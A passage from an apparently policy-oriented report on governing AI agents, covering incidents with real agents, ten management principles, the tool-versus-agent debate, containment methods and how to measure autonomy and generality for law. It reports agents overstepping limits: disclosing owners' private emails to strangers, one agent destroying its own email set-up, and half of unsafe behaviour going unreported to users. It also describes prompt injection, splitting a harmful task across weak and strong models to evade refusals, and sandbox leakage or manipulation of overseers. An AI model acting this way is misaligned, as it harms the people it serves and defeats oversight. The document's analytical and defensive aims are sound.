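An agent needs to know whose instructions to follow. In the laboratory study, one agent refused a stranger's request for a Social Security number. But when the stranger asked for the whole email containing it, the agent sent everything, including bank and medical details. The agent Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be short of time. Checking the requester's identity would have blocked both disclosures, and so would a rule against sending the owner's emails to anyone else.

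An attacker can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent will read. The model receives these instructions as text, just as it receives its owner's commands, and may follow them. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites the laboratory study's finding that agents cannot reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from other people's. If so, prompt injection is a structural weakness that better filters can reduce but not remove. The safest response is to avoid giving an agent that reads strangers' messages both access to private data and a way to send it out.

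The laboratory set-up made such failures more likely because it didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent (Claw Times). Many ordinary users probably ignore that advice too. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so their results don't show how common failures are. The agents resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge emails.

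### Errors that spread between agents

One agent can check another's work, but this helps little if both miss the same errors, as two copies of the same model may well do.

In the second phase of the shop trial, Anthropic appointed another agent as the shopkeeper's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

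False information can also spread between agents with different owners. After Ash erased its email set-up, it posted about this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then added Ash to a public list of offenders, wrongly accusing it of stealing a password. This did no serious harm, but if other agents used such lists to decide whom to trade with, one agent's mistake could exclude an innocent business from many transactions.

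### Whether low competence protects people

Weakness arguably makes an agent safer. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would complete a 500-step plan without an error less than 1% of the time, so it would probably fail at an elaborate fraud or a long attempt to evade its operators. Haykel observes that the incidents in his 2025 survey mainly came from error or incompetence, and that more capable agents could add other dangers, such as skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Weak agents also tend to fail visibly. For example, Anthropic's shopkeeper promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, which made it obvious that it was not a reliable manager. The proposed safe harbour for weak systems is easiest to defend on these grounds.

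An agent usually has to get many steps right to complete a task, but a single wrong step can cause an accident. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps, and 1% of those errors destroy something important. It then has about a 1% chance of doing serious damage in a 100-step task. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) cites a report of more than 220,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. If each did one such task a day, together they would cause about 2,200 serious accidents daily. The error rates are invented, but the example shows how a risk that is tolerable for one owner can become a large problem across a society.

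Incompetence also does little to stop outsiders from deliberately using an agent to cause harm. An attacker who plants instructions in an email has already planned the attack and needs the agent only for its access. An agent with poor judgement is also more useful to the attacker.

Users also notice an incompetent agent's failures less reliably than it seems. Half of the unsafe behaviour that Jha and colleagues observed went unreported to the user. A moderately competent agent may be riskier than a very incompetent one, because its owner sees it succeed often enough to stop checking. Yue let her agent work on a more important inbox because it had done well on an unimportant one.

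Making an agent more competent does not reliably make it safe. Jha and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in every combination of model and scaffold they tested, and longer reasoning did not make it less frequent. They argue that more capable models are better at finding ways around an obstacle, including unsafe ones. Although low competence limits what an agent can achieve on purpose, only restricting its access limits the damage it can do by accident.

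### Strong models that act as weak agents

Shapira and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 for their strong performance on coding and general agent tasks. One of their agents set up an email service largely by itself, researching providers and working through faults for hours. Yet Ash later destroyed its email set-up when it could instead have suggested that the researcher change her password.

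These failures happen partly because expertise in a subject doesn't include knowledge of a particular workplace. A coding task usually has one user, a clear goal and a test that shows whether the program works. An office has several people with different authority, unwritten rules about privacy, and consequences that no test detects. An agent also has to know when to stop. Shapira and colleagues put their agents at level 2 on a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). The agents could carry out parts of a job alone, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, as level 3 requires.

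The scaffold also affects how well an agent performs. Anthropic's shopkeeper couldn't easily see what its stock had cost, and Yue's agent lost its most important instruction. A human expert lacking the same information might also have made bad decisions, though most would have noticed that something was missing.

Test scores can hide these problems. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks to see whether any benchmark was a sound basis for using agents in government. They looked for benchmarks that used realistic public-sector tasks, organised them into whole processes, and reported cost and fairness as well as success. None met all their criteria. An agent could therefore reach expert level on a benchmark and still do poorly in a benefits office. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than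 those in these incidents, but they can also end up in settings that their developers never tested.

### Ten principles for managing agents

A companion report to the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* sets out ten principles for managing the risks of general-purpose agents. The examples below apply these principles to cases like those above.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its current task needs | An email assistant can label messages but not delete them |
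| Traceable identity | Others can verify which agent acted and on whose behalf | A grocer can see that an agent placed an order, and for which customer |
| Auditability | Authorised people can reconstruct what the agent did | A protected log records the command that deleted a database |
| Validated deployment | Tests before release match the agent's autonomy and setting | Testers use a full-sized inbox |
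| Adversarial resilience | The agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Testers hide false instructions in emails |
| Multi-agent stability | Errors don't build up as agents interact | A shopkeeping agent can start only a few other agents |
| Runtime assurance | Checks during use show whether the agent still behaves as it did when approved | A separate monitor notices that a safety instruction has disappeared |
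| Interruptibility | People can pause, stop and reverse the agent's actions, and it can't interfere | A button on the owner's phone cuts off access to the inbox |
| Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted | The agent shows a short plan before it changes a database |
| Human oversight | People make the decision at set points, depending on the risk | The owner approves every permanent deletion |

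Least privilege is the most useful of these against incompetence, provided that software enforces it. An instruction can get lost, as Yue's did. Permissions should also change with the task, so an agent that needs to delete files for one task should lose that permission when the task ends.

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful, so owners will want to widen them. Doing so is less risky when the agent's actions are reversible. A scaffold can copy a database before each change, hold deleted emails for a month, or group an agent's actions so that a person can undo them all at once. But no one can take back a bank account number once a stranger has read it, so disclosures need to be blocked in advance.

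Human approval is best kept for the steps that remain risky. Singapore's government recommends it for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. People who see constant requests may start approving them without reading. Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, which suggests that some replace step-by-step approval with general supervision.

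Logs matter most when an agent's own report is false, so the scaffold should write them and the agent should not be able to edit them. Logs also help establish who was responsible. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told an industry conference that technology companies had engaged in "accountability laundering" by blaming their algorithms, Ahmed reports. A log combined with a verified identity would show whether a loss began with the owner's permissions, the developer's software or a stranger's message.

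According to the companion report, some of these practices are more developed than others. Least privilege comes from ordinary computer security and has well-tested tools, but methods for keeping groups of agents stable are still at an early stage.

### Few binding rules

The ten principles are voluntary. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one government framework written specifically for agents, and none from the European Union or the United States. Singapore published that framework in January 2026, and it is also guidance. The paper's count leaves out China, where the internet regulator issued a guide in 2026 that calls for a central register of agents, and the industry ministry recommended against giving agents administrator privileges.

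Some general laws cover part of the problem. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log their activity automatically and let a person interrupt them, but an assistant that sorts personal email would not usually count as high-risk. Companies can also be liable for what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund.

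Liability works poorly for small losses, because few people would sue over a loss such as $31 spent on eggs. One of Haykel's options is a no-fault fund that would compensate people quickly without deciding who was to blame. If developers paid into it according to how many accidents their agents caused, the fund would also give them a reason to narrow those agents' permissions before a law required it.

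## Does a system with two of the properties stay that way?

A system with two of the properties often gains the third. A customer can turn an oracle into an agent by adding a scaffold, and a weak general agent can become competent as soon as someone replaces its model with a stronger one. Making a narrow system general is harder, because it usually takes a new or retrained model. Several limited systems working together can also have a property that each of them lacks.

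### The argument over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent with goals of its own. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. It isn't trying to make anyone take that route, so it has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another.

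Karnofsky described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then explains that action to a person, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could almost always separate the two steps, so even an extremely intelligent system could run as a tool.

He also answered three objections. If people wanted a tool to improve itself, they could let it do so for a fixed number of rounds, ending with a new tool. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and wait for approval. Some people might still build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but they would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and he thought the right response was security measures to stop them.

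The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents commercially, because tools have to wait for people, who are slow. If human checks take a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, even infinitely fast software can't speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/*h*. If a trader accounts for half the delay, for example, the process can at most double in speed. People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human's mistakes.

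Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can always decide not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. Relying on tools would therefore be a "highly unstable equilibrium".

Stuart Armstrong, who later helped design the counterfactual oracle, saw a danger in a tool's advice. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources its owner has, which include the tool. If a company asks how to raise its profits, the best plan may be to let the tool run the company. The plan might not make this explicit, and could instead lead the managers to consult the tool so often that it is in charge. One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would not create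 an agent to carry on with it. The reply was that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest one that turns it into an agent. That exchange ended with the remark that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. The discussion did not settle how far Armstrong's argument applies beyond toy examples.

### What happened to chatbots

The first popular chatbots were tools in Karnofsky's sense. Programmers soon built scaffolds around the models, such as AutoGPT, that carried out whatever the model proposed. This was as easy as Karnofsky's description implies, since his tool and agent programs differ only in that last step.

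Developers then trained models to act. Aguirre lists retraining models to use tools and scaffolds better as a standard way to improve them. *AgencyBench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, found signs of such training. In ten scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% better in Anthropic's own scaffold than in the researchers' general one. Two open models from other companies, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also scored better in Anthropic's scaffold, by 10.6% and 8.6%, and the researchers suggested that their developers might have trained them to fit it.

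Branwen was right about the economics, because companies and their customers wanted work done and the accidents with early agents did not stop them. The claim about learning has held up less well. Language models gained most of their knowledge from the prediction stage of training, which involves no action. This gives some support to projects such as Bengio's Scientist AI. But learning by prediction didn't keep models purely tool-like. Branwen thought the idea of a tool developing dangerous plans was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, proved able to imitate agents.

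People made the change without being asked, so no tool had to recommend its own promotion, which is what Armstrong had feared. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does report a related bias: language models repeatedly rank AI first when people ask them to recommend options in several fields. The most likely cause is enthusiasm for AI in the training text, so this is only weak evidence for Armstrong's argument. But it shows that a model's advice can push people towards relying on AI even if the model has no plan to do so.

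A scaffold can also make a system less autonomous. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), researchers asked agents to work out how to select training data. The model produced only plans with a weak scaffold but produced working selection rules with a strong one. The strong scaffold also gave the model much more guidance on how to proceed, so the system performed better but had less autonomy.

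### Making a narrow system general

A scaffold does little for a narrow system. Giving AlphaFold a web browser and an email account would achieve nothing, because it can't read. As Aguirre notes, narrow AI needs retraining for each new task. Engineers collect examples of the task and adjust the network's weights until it does well on them, often mixing in old examples so that it doesn't lose its earlier skills. A car's driving system retrained on lorries can drive both, but it is no closer to drafting a contract. Each extension takes data, money and testing, so a developer is unlikely to extend a system by accident.

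The quicker route is to build a general model into the product, which developers have good reason to do. Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road, even though driving looks like a narrow task. It may have to interpret a handwritten "road closed" sign or a police officer's gestures. He describes a compromise in which developers use half of their computing power for general training and half for training in a single field. The resulting system would be superhuman in that field and close to human level elsewhere. It might be sold for one job even though its model could do many.

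Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system can have broad knowledge without behaving broadly. A translation program would benefit from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. The distinction is sound as long as something enforces the limit on the system's output. If the translator is a general language model that has only been told to translate, a user may be able to get it to do something else just by asking.

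### Making a weak agent competent

A weak general agent already has tools, permissions and a wide range of tasks, so it needs only a better model to gain the third property, intelligence. In OpenClaw, the owner chooses the model, and changing it can be as simple as editing a setting. If the agent uses a model over the internet, the provider may replace that model without the owner doing anything.

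*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, shows how much a system can improve when its model is replaced. On a test of fixing faults in real software, a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of the problems with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. A better scaffold can help nearly as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of the problems in one scaffold and 53.6% in another. Owners can also improve some abilities without changing the model by giving it more computing time on each problem.

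*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested models on questions that require an assistant to take several steps. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved the accuracy of a Claude Opus model by up to 28 percentage points, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to their scaffolds. The survey's results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, perhaps because it used different tasks. A developer who finds an agent weak in one scaffold therefore can't assume that it will be weak in a customer's.

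Aguirre warns that pushing one of the three properties very hard "tends to increase it in the others". Language models fit this well, since becoming more competent let them finish longer tasks alone and so made them more autonomous. Self-driving cars fit too, if driving reliably requires general knowledge. But chess programs have been superhuman for decades without becoming more general, and AlphaFold's skill has not spread to other work. The difference is probably that everything a chess program needs to know is on the board, while a self-driving car also needs to know about things beyond the road. The warning therefore applies best to systems that work in the open world, including most products that regulators worry about.

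### Many limited systems together

Some researchers hope to get the benefits of all three properties by combining systems that each lack at least one. Drexler proposed a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a part or testing a program. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task. The collection would produce agents, among other things, but would not have to be an agent itself. He thought a single general agent would add so little value that people would have little reason to build it. *Engineering the future* describes a similar composite of AI components and ordinary software. No component would come close to having all three properties, and people would make the important decisions. Aguirre also wants the components to communicate in ways that people can follow, even if this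 is less efficient.

Drexler wrote four years later that his general model still fitted events quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He correctly predicted that companies would divide work among many specialised programs, but underestimated the appeal of general agents. He also acknowledged in his report that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that people need to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

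Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss that last problem in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They warn of a "patchwork AGI", a group of limited agents that is generally intelligent although none of its members is. In their example, no agent in the group could produce a financial report alone. The agent that receives the request asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them with code, and then writes the report.

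Even a simple vote can raise competence. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With eleven such agents, the figure is almost 99%. Copies of one model make many of the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Better coordination can help too. *CORE-Bench* tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve every task in the benchmark's latest version when given the best scaffold for each. The model already had the abilities to solve the tasks, but the researchers chose the scaffolds with hindsight, and a coordinating program would have to choose them in advance.

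A patchwork could form slowly, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinating program. It might not need a coordinator if agents can find and hire each other. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice right away, because there would be no single system to test. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

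Drexler, Aguirre and the DeepMind researchers describe much the same structure, and the DeepMind paper cites Drexler as a forerunner. The main question is whether anyone designs the whole system. An engineer who builds a composite can decide what each part may do and where a person must approve. Nobody makes those decisions for thousands of agents that belong to different companies and meet online. The DeepMind researchers still think a group might be easier to govern than one powerful system, because outsiders can observe and restrict messages between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. This is plausible if the agents have to communicate through monitored channels, but at present they mostly don't.

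The leading models of late 2026 already combine all three properties, so producing such a system no longer requires a patchwork of agents. Patchworks remain a problem for any rule that treats each agent separately, because every agent in a powerful group could qualify as weak or narrow.

### Methods for holding a property down

Sandboxing limits an agent's autonomy by running it in an isolated environment where the operator controls every channel to the outside, such as payments, emails or commands to other computers. But the agent is useful largely because of those channels, and each is also a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They add that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its actions, and that it may not be possible to fully contain a single agent. Owners can also remove a sandbox whenever they want, and they face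 commercial pressure to do so, for the reasons Branwen gave.

Developers can limit a finished model's generality through machine unlearning, which trains it to do badly in a hazardous subject, such as making biological weapons, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The suppressed knowledge is easy to restore. Casper and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tamper-resistant methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where one step is a single adjustment of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data works better, making a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training did. Neither approach makes a general model narrow, because a chatbot that knows nothing about viruses can still write software, give legal advice and plan a journey.

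Using a model only as capable as the task requires limits the system's intelligence. Many people use chatbots to look up facts or summarise documents, and a small model can do this well. Weaker models are usually cheaper, which encourages people to use them, but nothing stops people from switching once a better model becomes affordable. An attacker can also combine a weak model with a stronger one. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can use a weak model without safeguards to split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, then give the difficult ones to a strong model that would have refused the whole task.

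Of these methods, filtering the training data has been the hardest to undo, because anyone trying has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Whoever controls a system can remove its sandbox or switch to a different model within minutes.

### Which pairing lasts, and when to classify again

Autonomy with intelligence is the most stable pairing. A trading program or a driving system built for one job will stay narrow until its developer makes an expensive and obvious change to broaden it. This holds only if the system has no general model inside, and more of these systems are likely to include one as developers look for reliability.

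The other two pairings can gain the third property within hours. Any customer with programming access can make an oracle autonomous by adding a scaffold, though someone has to decide to do it. A weak general agent is probably the least stable pairing, because its owner wants it to be more competent, better models keep getting cheaper, and a routine update can make it more intelligent.

A classification made at release therefore needs renewing when certain things happen:

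| Event | What may change |
|---|---|
| Someone connects an oracle to tools, or lets it run in a loop | Autonomy |
| An owner removes a step that required human approval | Autonomy |
| A provider replaces or retrains the underlying model | Intelligence, and often autonomy |
| Engineers change the scaffold or allow much more computing per task | Intelligence and autonomy |
| A developer retrains a narrow system for a new kind of task, or builds a general model into it | Generality |
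| Agents gain the ability to give each other work, or a new program starts to coordinate them | All three, for the group |
| A developer publishes the model's weights | Any property that the developer was holding down |

The duty to report a change has to fall on whoever makes it, often a customer rather than the developer. Regulators also can't ignore a change because it looks small. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* found that a scaffold's complexity did not predict how well it worked, and that a minimal one could nearly match a full-featured one. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a short, fixed set of tests after each change and require a full review only if the results shift.

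Those tests should use the scaffold that customers will use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was an estimated 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on another, which tested agents on websites. A regulator who ran the second benchmark in a different scaffold from the customers' would have learned little about the product on sale.

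Some changes happen without any event to report. For example, users may discover that a model can do something its developer never tested. Tomašev and colleagues recommend recertifying agents periodically as tests improve, and an expiry date on each classification would have the same effect.

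## Can the three properties be measured well enough for a legal test?

A law that sorts AI systems by capability profile needs a test for each property that gives the same result whether a company, a regulator or a court applies it. Autonomy is the closest to having such a test, because an inspector can check what a system may do without human approval. How general a system is and whether it matches human experts are harder to determine, and the best-known measure of what agents can do is too imprecise to show which side of a legal threshold a model falls on.

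### What a legal definition has to do

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) drew six requirements for legal definitions from American and European law and judged how well definitions based on a system's capabilities would meet them. Some of the requirements are binding. American courts can strike down a law so vague that people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning, and European Union law must not go further than its aims require.

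| Requirement | What it demands | Do capability definitions meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | The definition leaves out systems that need no regulation | No. Industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects |
| Not under-inclusive | It covers every system that needs regulation | No. A risk rarely comes from one capability alone |
| Precise | It is clear whether a given system is covered | Yes. A system can often either do the thing or not |
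| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Yes. Most capabilities are intuitive |
| Practicable | Deciding a case takes little effort and only information that people usually have | Yes. Some capabilities already have legal definitions |
| Flexible | It still works as technology changes | Yes |

The capabilities that got good marks are simple ones, such as moving objects or making decisions without a person. Autonomy, generality and intelligence come in degrees, so a law would also have to set how much of each counts as strong. Schuett doubted that any definition of generality could meet the requirements, mainly because he expected any such definition to be very vague. He suggested that a law on AGI should instead name narrower capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to keep improving its own performance.

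Courts apply vague terms such as "reasonable care", but Schuett argues that vagueness is a matter of degree, and that leaving a term to the courts only changes who has to define it. Judges have also had generations of cases to work out what reasonable care means, and AI changes too quickly for them to do the same.

### Levels of human involvement

Carmakers already use graded levels of autonomy. A standard from SAE International, an engineering body, has six levels, from 0 (the human does all the driving) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). At Level 2 the driver must stay engaged, at Level 3 the driver must be ready to take over, and at Level 4 the car needs no driver under stated conditions. Policymakers in the United States and the European Union have adopted these definitions.

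*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapted the scale to AI agents in general. At A.0 a system can act only as its user dictates. At A.2 it automates a range of tasks, but the user must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most tasks alone and needs the user's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it has no oversight.

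These levels describe an arrangement between a system and the people around it, so an inspector can check much of that arrangement by reading the system's permissions and approval steps. The scale is less precise than the one for cars, because driving is one task and an agent may have hundreds. For example, an assistant might send emails freely but need approval for payments. A law could rate such a system by the most consequential action it may take alone.

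Human approval of an AI system's actions can be a formality if the person approving them is as rushed as the Patriot crew that fired on a British jet. A legal test would need to check whether that person has enough time and information to refuse.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a numerical measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, has each model attempt them several times, and fits a curve to the results:

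*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) restates this relationship in a form that gives the horizon for any success rate.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, and if the curve held that far, the horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. A legislator worried about what an agent might sometimes achieve would want the 50% figure, while one worried about accidents would want the 99% figure. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

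Time horizons have grown fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so if a law set the limit at eight hours, nobody could say with confidence whether that model was over it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

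METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Part of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long people take to do the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these figures as large as the usual difference between people would move every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the measure is much better for estimating how fast models improve than for estimating a single model's horizon.

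A legal limit on time horizons could also separate models that hardly differ. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, whereas difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A ten-minute limit would therefore have separated models with nearly the same ability. Any fixed limit would also become outdated quickly. If horizons double every four months, a limit set at the best model's level will be 64 times too low two years later.

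A more basic problem with using the time horizon to test autonomy is that it mostly measures competence. It shows how hard a task an agent can finish without help, so it combines the two properties. METR stresses that it isn't the length of time an agent can act alone. A bad email assistant with full access to its owner's accounts might run for weeks and have a time horizon of a few minutes.

The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. They were extrapolated from another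 index, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but METR's own account would lead us to expect a large gap between tasks like these and real work.

### Counting domains and abilities

Generality is hard to measure in the obvious way, by counting the domains in which a system works, because there is no agreed list of domains. For example, a legal assistant that handles tax law and contract law covers one domain or two, depending on whether those fields count separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for generality runs from a single task (G.1) through a closely related set of tasks (G.2) and several different domains (G.3) to a majority of human cognitive domains (G.4). A regulator would need a list of domains to apply G.4.

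Psychologists offer a list of abilities instead. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of how human mental abilities divide up. The paper weights ten abilities equally, including knowledge, reasoning and long-term memory, and compares AI with a well-educated adult on each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Aguilera Briones notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the results were uneven, strong where knowledge matters and severely weak in storing new memories.

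This is far more precise than "wide scope", but very different systems can get the same total. A model with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory would score 90%, and it isn't clear whether a law should call it general. A scaffold that keeps notes might make up for some of the missing memory, so the score also depends on whether testers examine the model or the product. Because each ability has a pass mark based on human performance, the total rises with competence as well as breadth.

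The total also doesn't show how efficiently a system picks up new skills, which is how the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence. He tests this with puzzles that people find easy. The best entry in his 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden ones. Aguilera Briones used several families of definition to check the claim that the AI of that period was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. Only the definitions based on performance supported the claim, while those based on human abilities and on efficient learning did not. More test results would not have settled the matter, because the definitions measure different things.

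A driving system is clearly narrow and a chatbot clearly general, even without a list of domains. But two careful assessors could disagree about specialised products built on general models, which are becoming more common. Defenders of the three-part profile can fairly reply to Schuett that most cases are easy only as long as few products lie in between.

### Which experts, and which tasks

Intelligence counts as strong when a system matches human experts, so the result depends on who the testers compare it with. On the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists working without AI scored 22%, so a model could match them while getting most of the questions wrong. Studies of driverless cars compare them with everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers. Comparing them with professional drivers would be stricter and arguably closer to what "expert" means.

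The human times also depend on test conditions. METR's testers have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior knowledge of the project, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner, so METR thinks its times are likely too long. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

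The choice of tasks can change whether a system passes the test. The leading models of late 2026 do original mathematics, yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard the group expects of an employee. For one open-ended task in its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks depend on judgement, and training has improved models most where a computer can check the answer.

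A law could avoid much of this problem for narrow systems by specifying the task and the comparison group, for example the crash rate of licensed taxi drivers in the same city. A general system has to be tested on many tasks, and the tests go out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A statute that named a particular test would soon be useless. One that required an agency to keep a set of tests current would last longer but give developers less certainty.

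A common criticism of benchmarks, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. This is a serious problem for forecasting, but it matters less for a legal threshold, which only has to place systems correctly above or below a single point. Unequal units would become a problem if a law made fines or duties proportional to the score.

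### Schemes with several dimensions

"Levels of AGI", an early scheme of this kind published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, rates performance and generality separately. A system is "Emerging" if it performs roughly as well as an unskilled person, "Competent" if it matches the median skilled adult, "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "Virtuoso" if it reaches the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo was rated a narrow Virtuoso, while the chatbots of the time were only Emerging AGI. Autonomy did not affect the level, because the researchers treated it as a choice about how people use a system.

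Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions: autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy. Goal complexity is how well a system can break a goal into parts and balance them. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, which depends on both its power and its setting. The same degree of power scores lowest in a simulation, higher where a person has to act on the output, and highest in the physical world.

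| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Measuring efficacy separately from autonomy resolves a problem with the three circles, where AlphaGo seemed as autonomous as a self-driving car because it makes long sequences of moves unaided. AlphaGo can be fairly autonomous and still score 1 for efficacy, because its moves affect only the game board.

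No dimension in the scheme directly records how well a system performs, so AlphaGo's row doesn't show that it beats the best human players. The researchers also based the ratings on their own judgement. They offer the efficacy scale as a rough guide that needs more work, and they expect a system's profile to change when someone gives the same model new tools.

### One system under two schemes

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model that could operate a web browser, is a good borderline case. Under "Levels of AGI", both it and ChatGPT-3.5 are Emerging AGI, so a law that applied from the Competent level upwards would cover neither. Giving Claude a browser would not change this unless it also improved Claude's performance.

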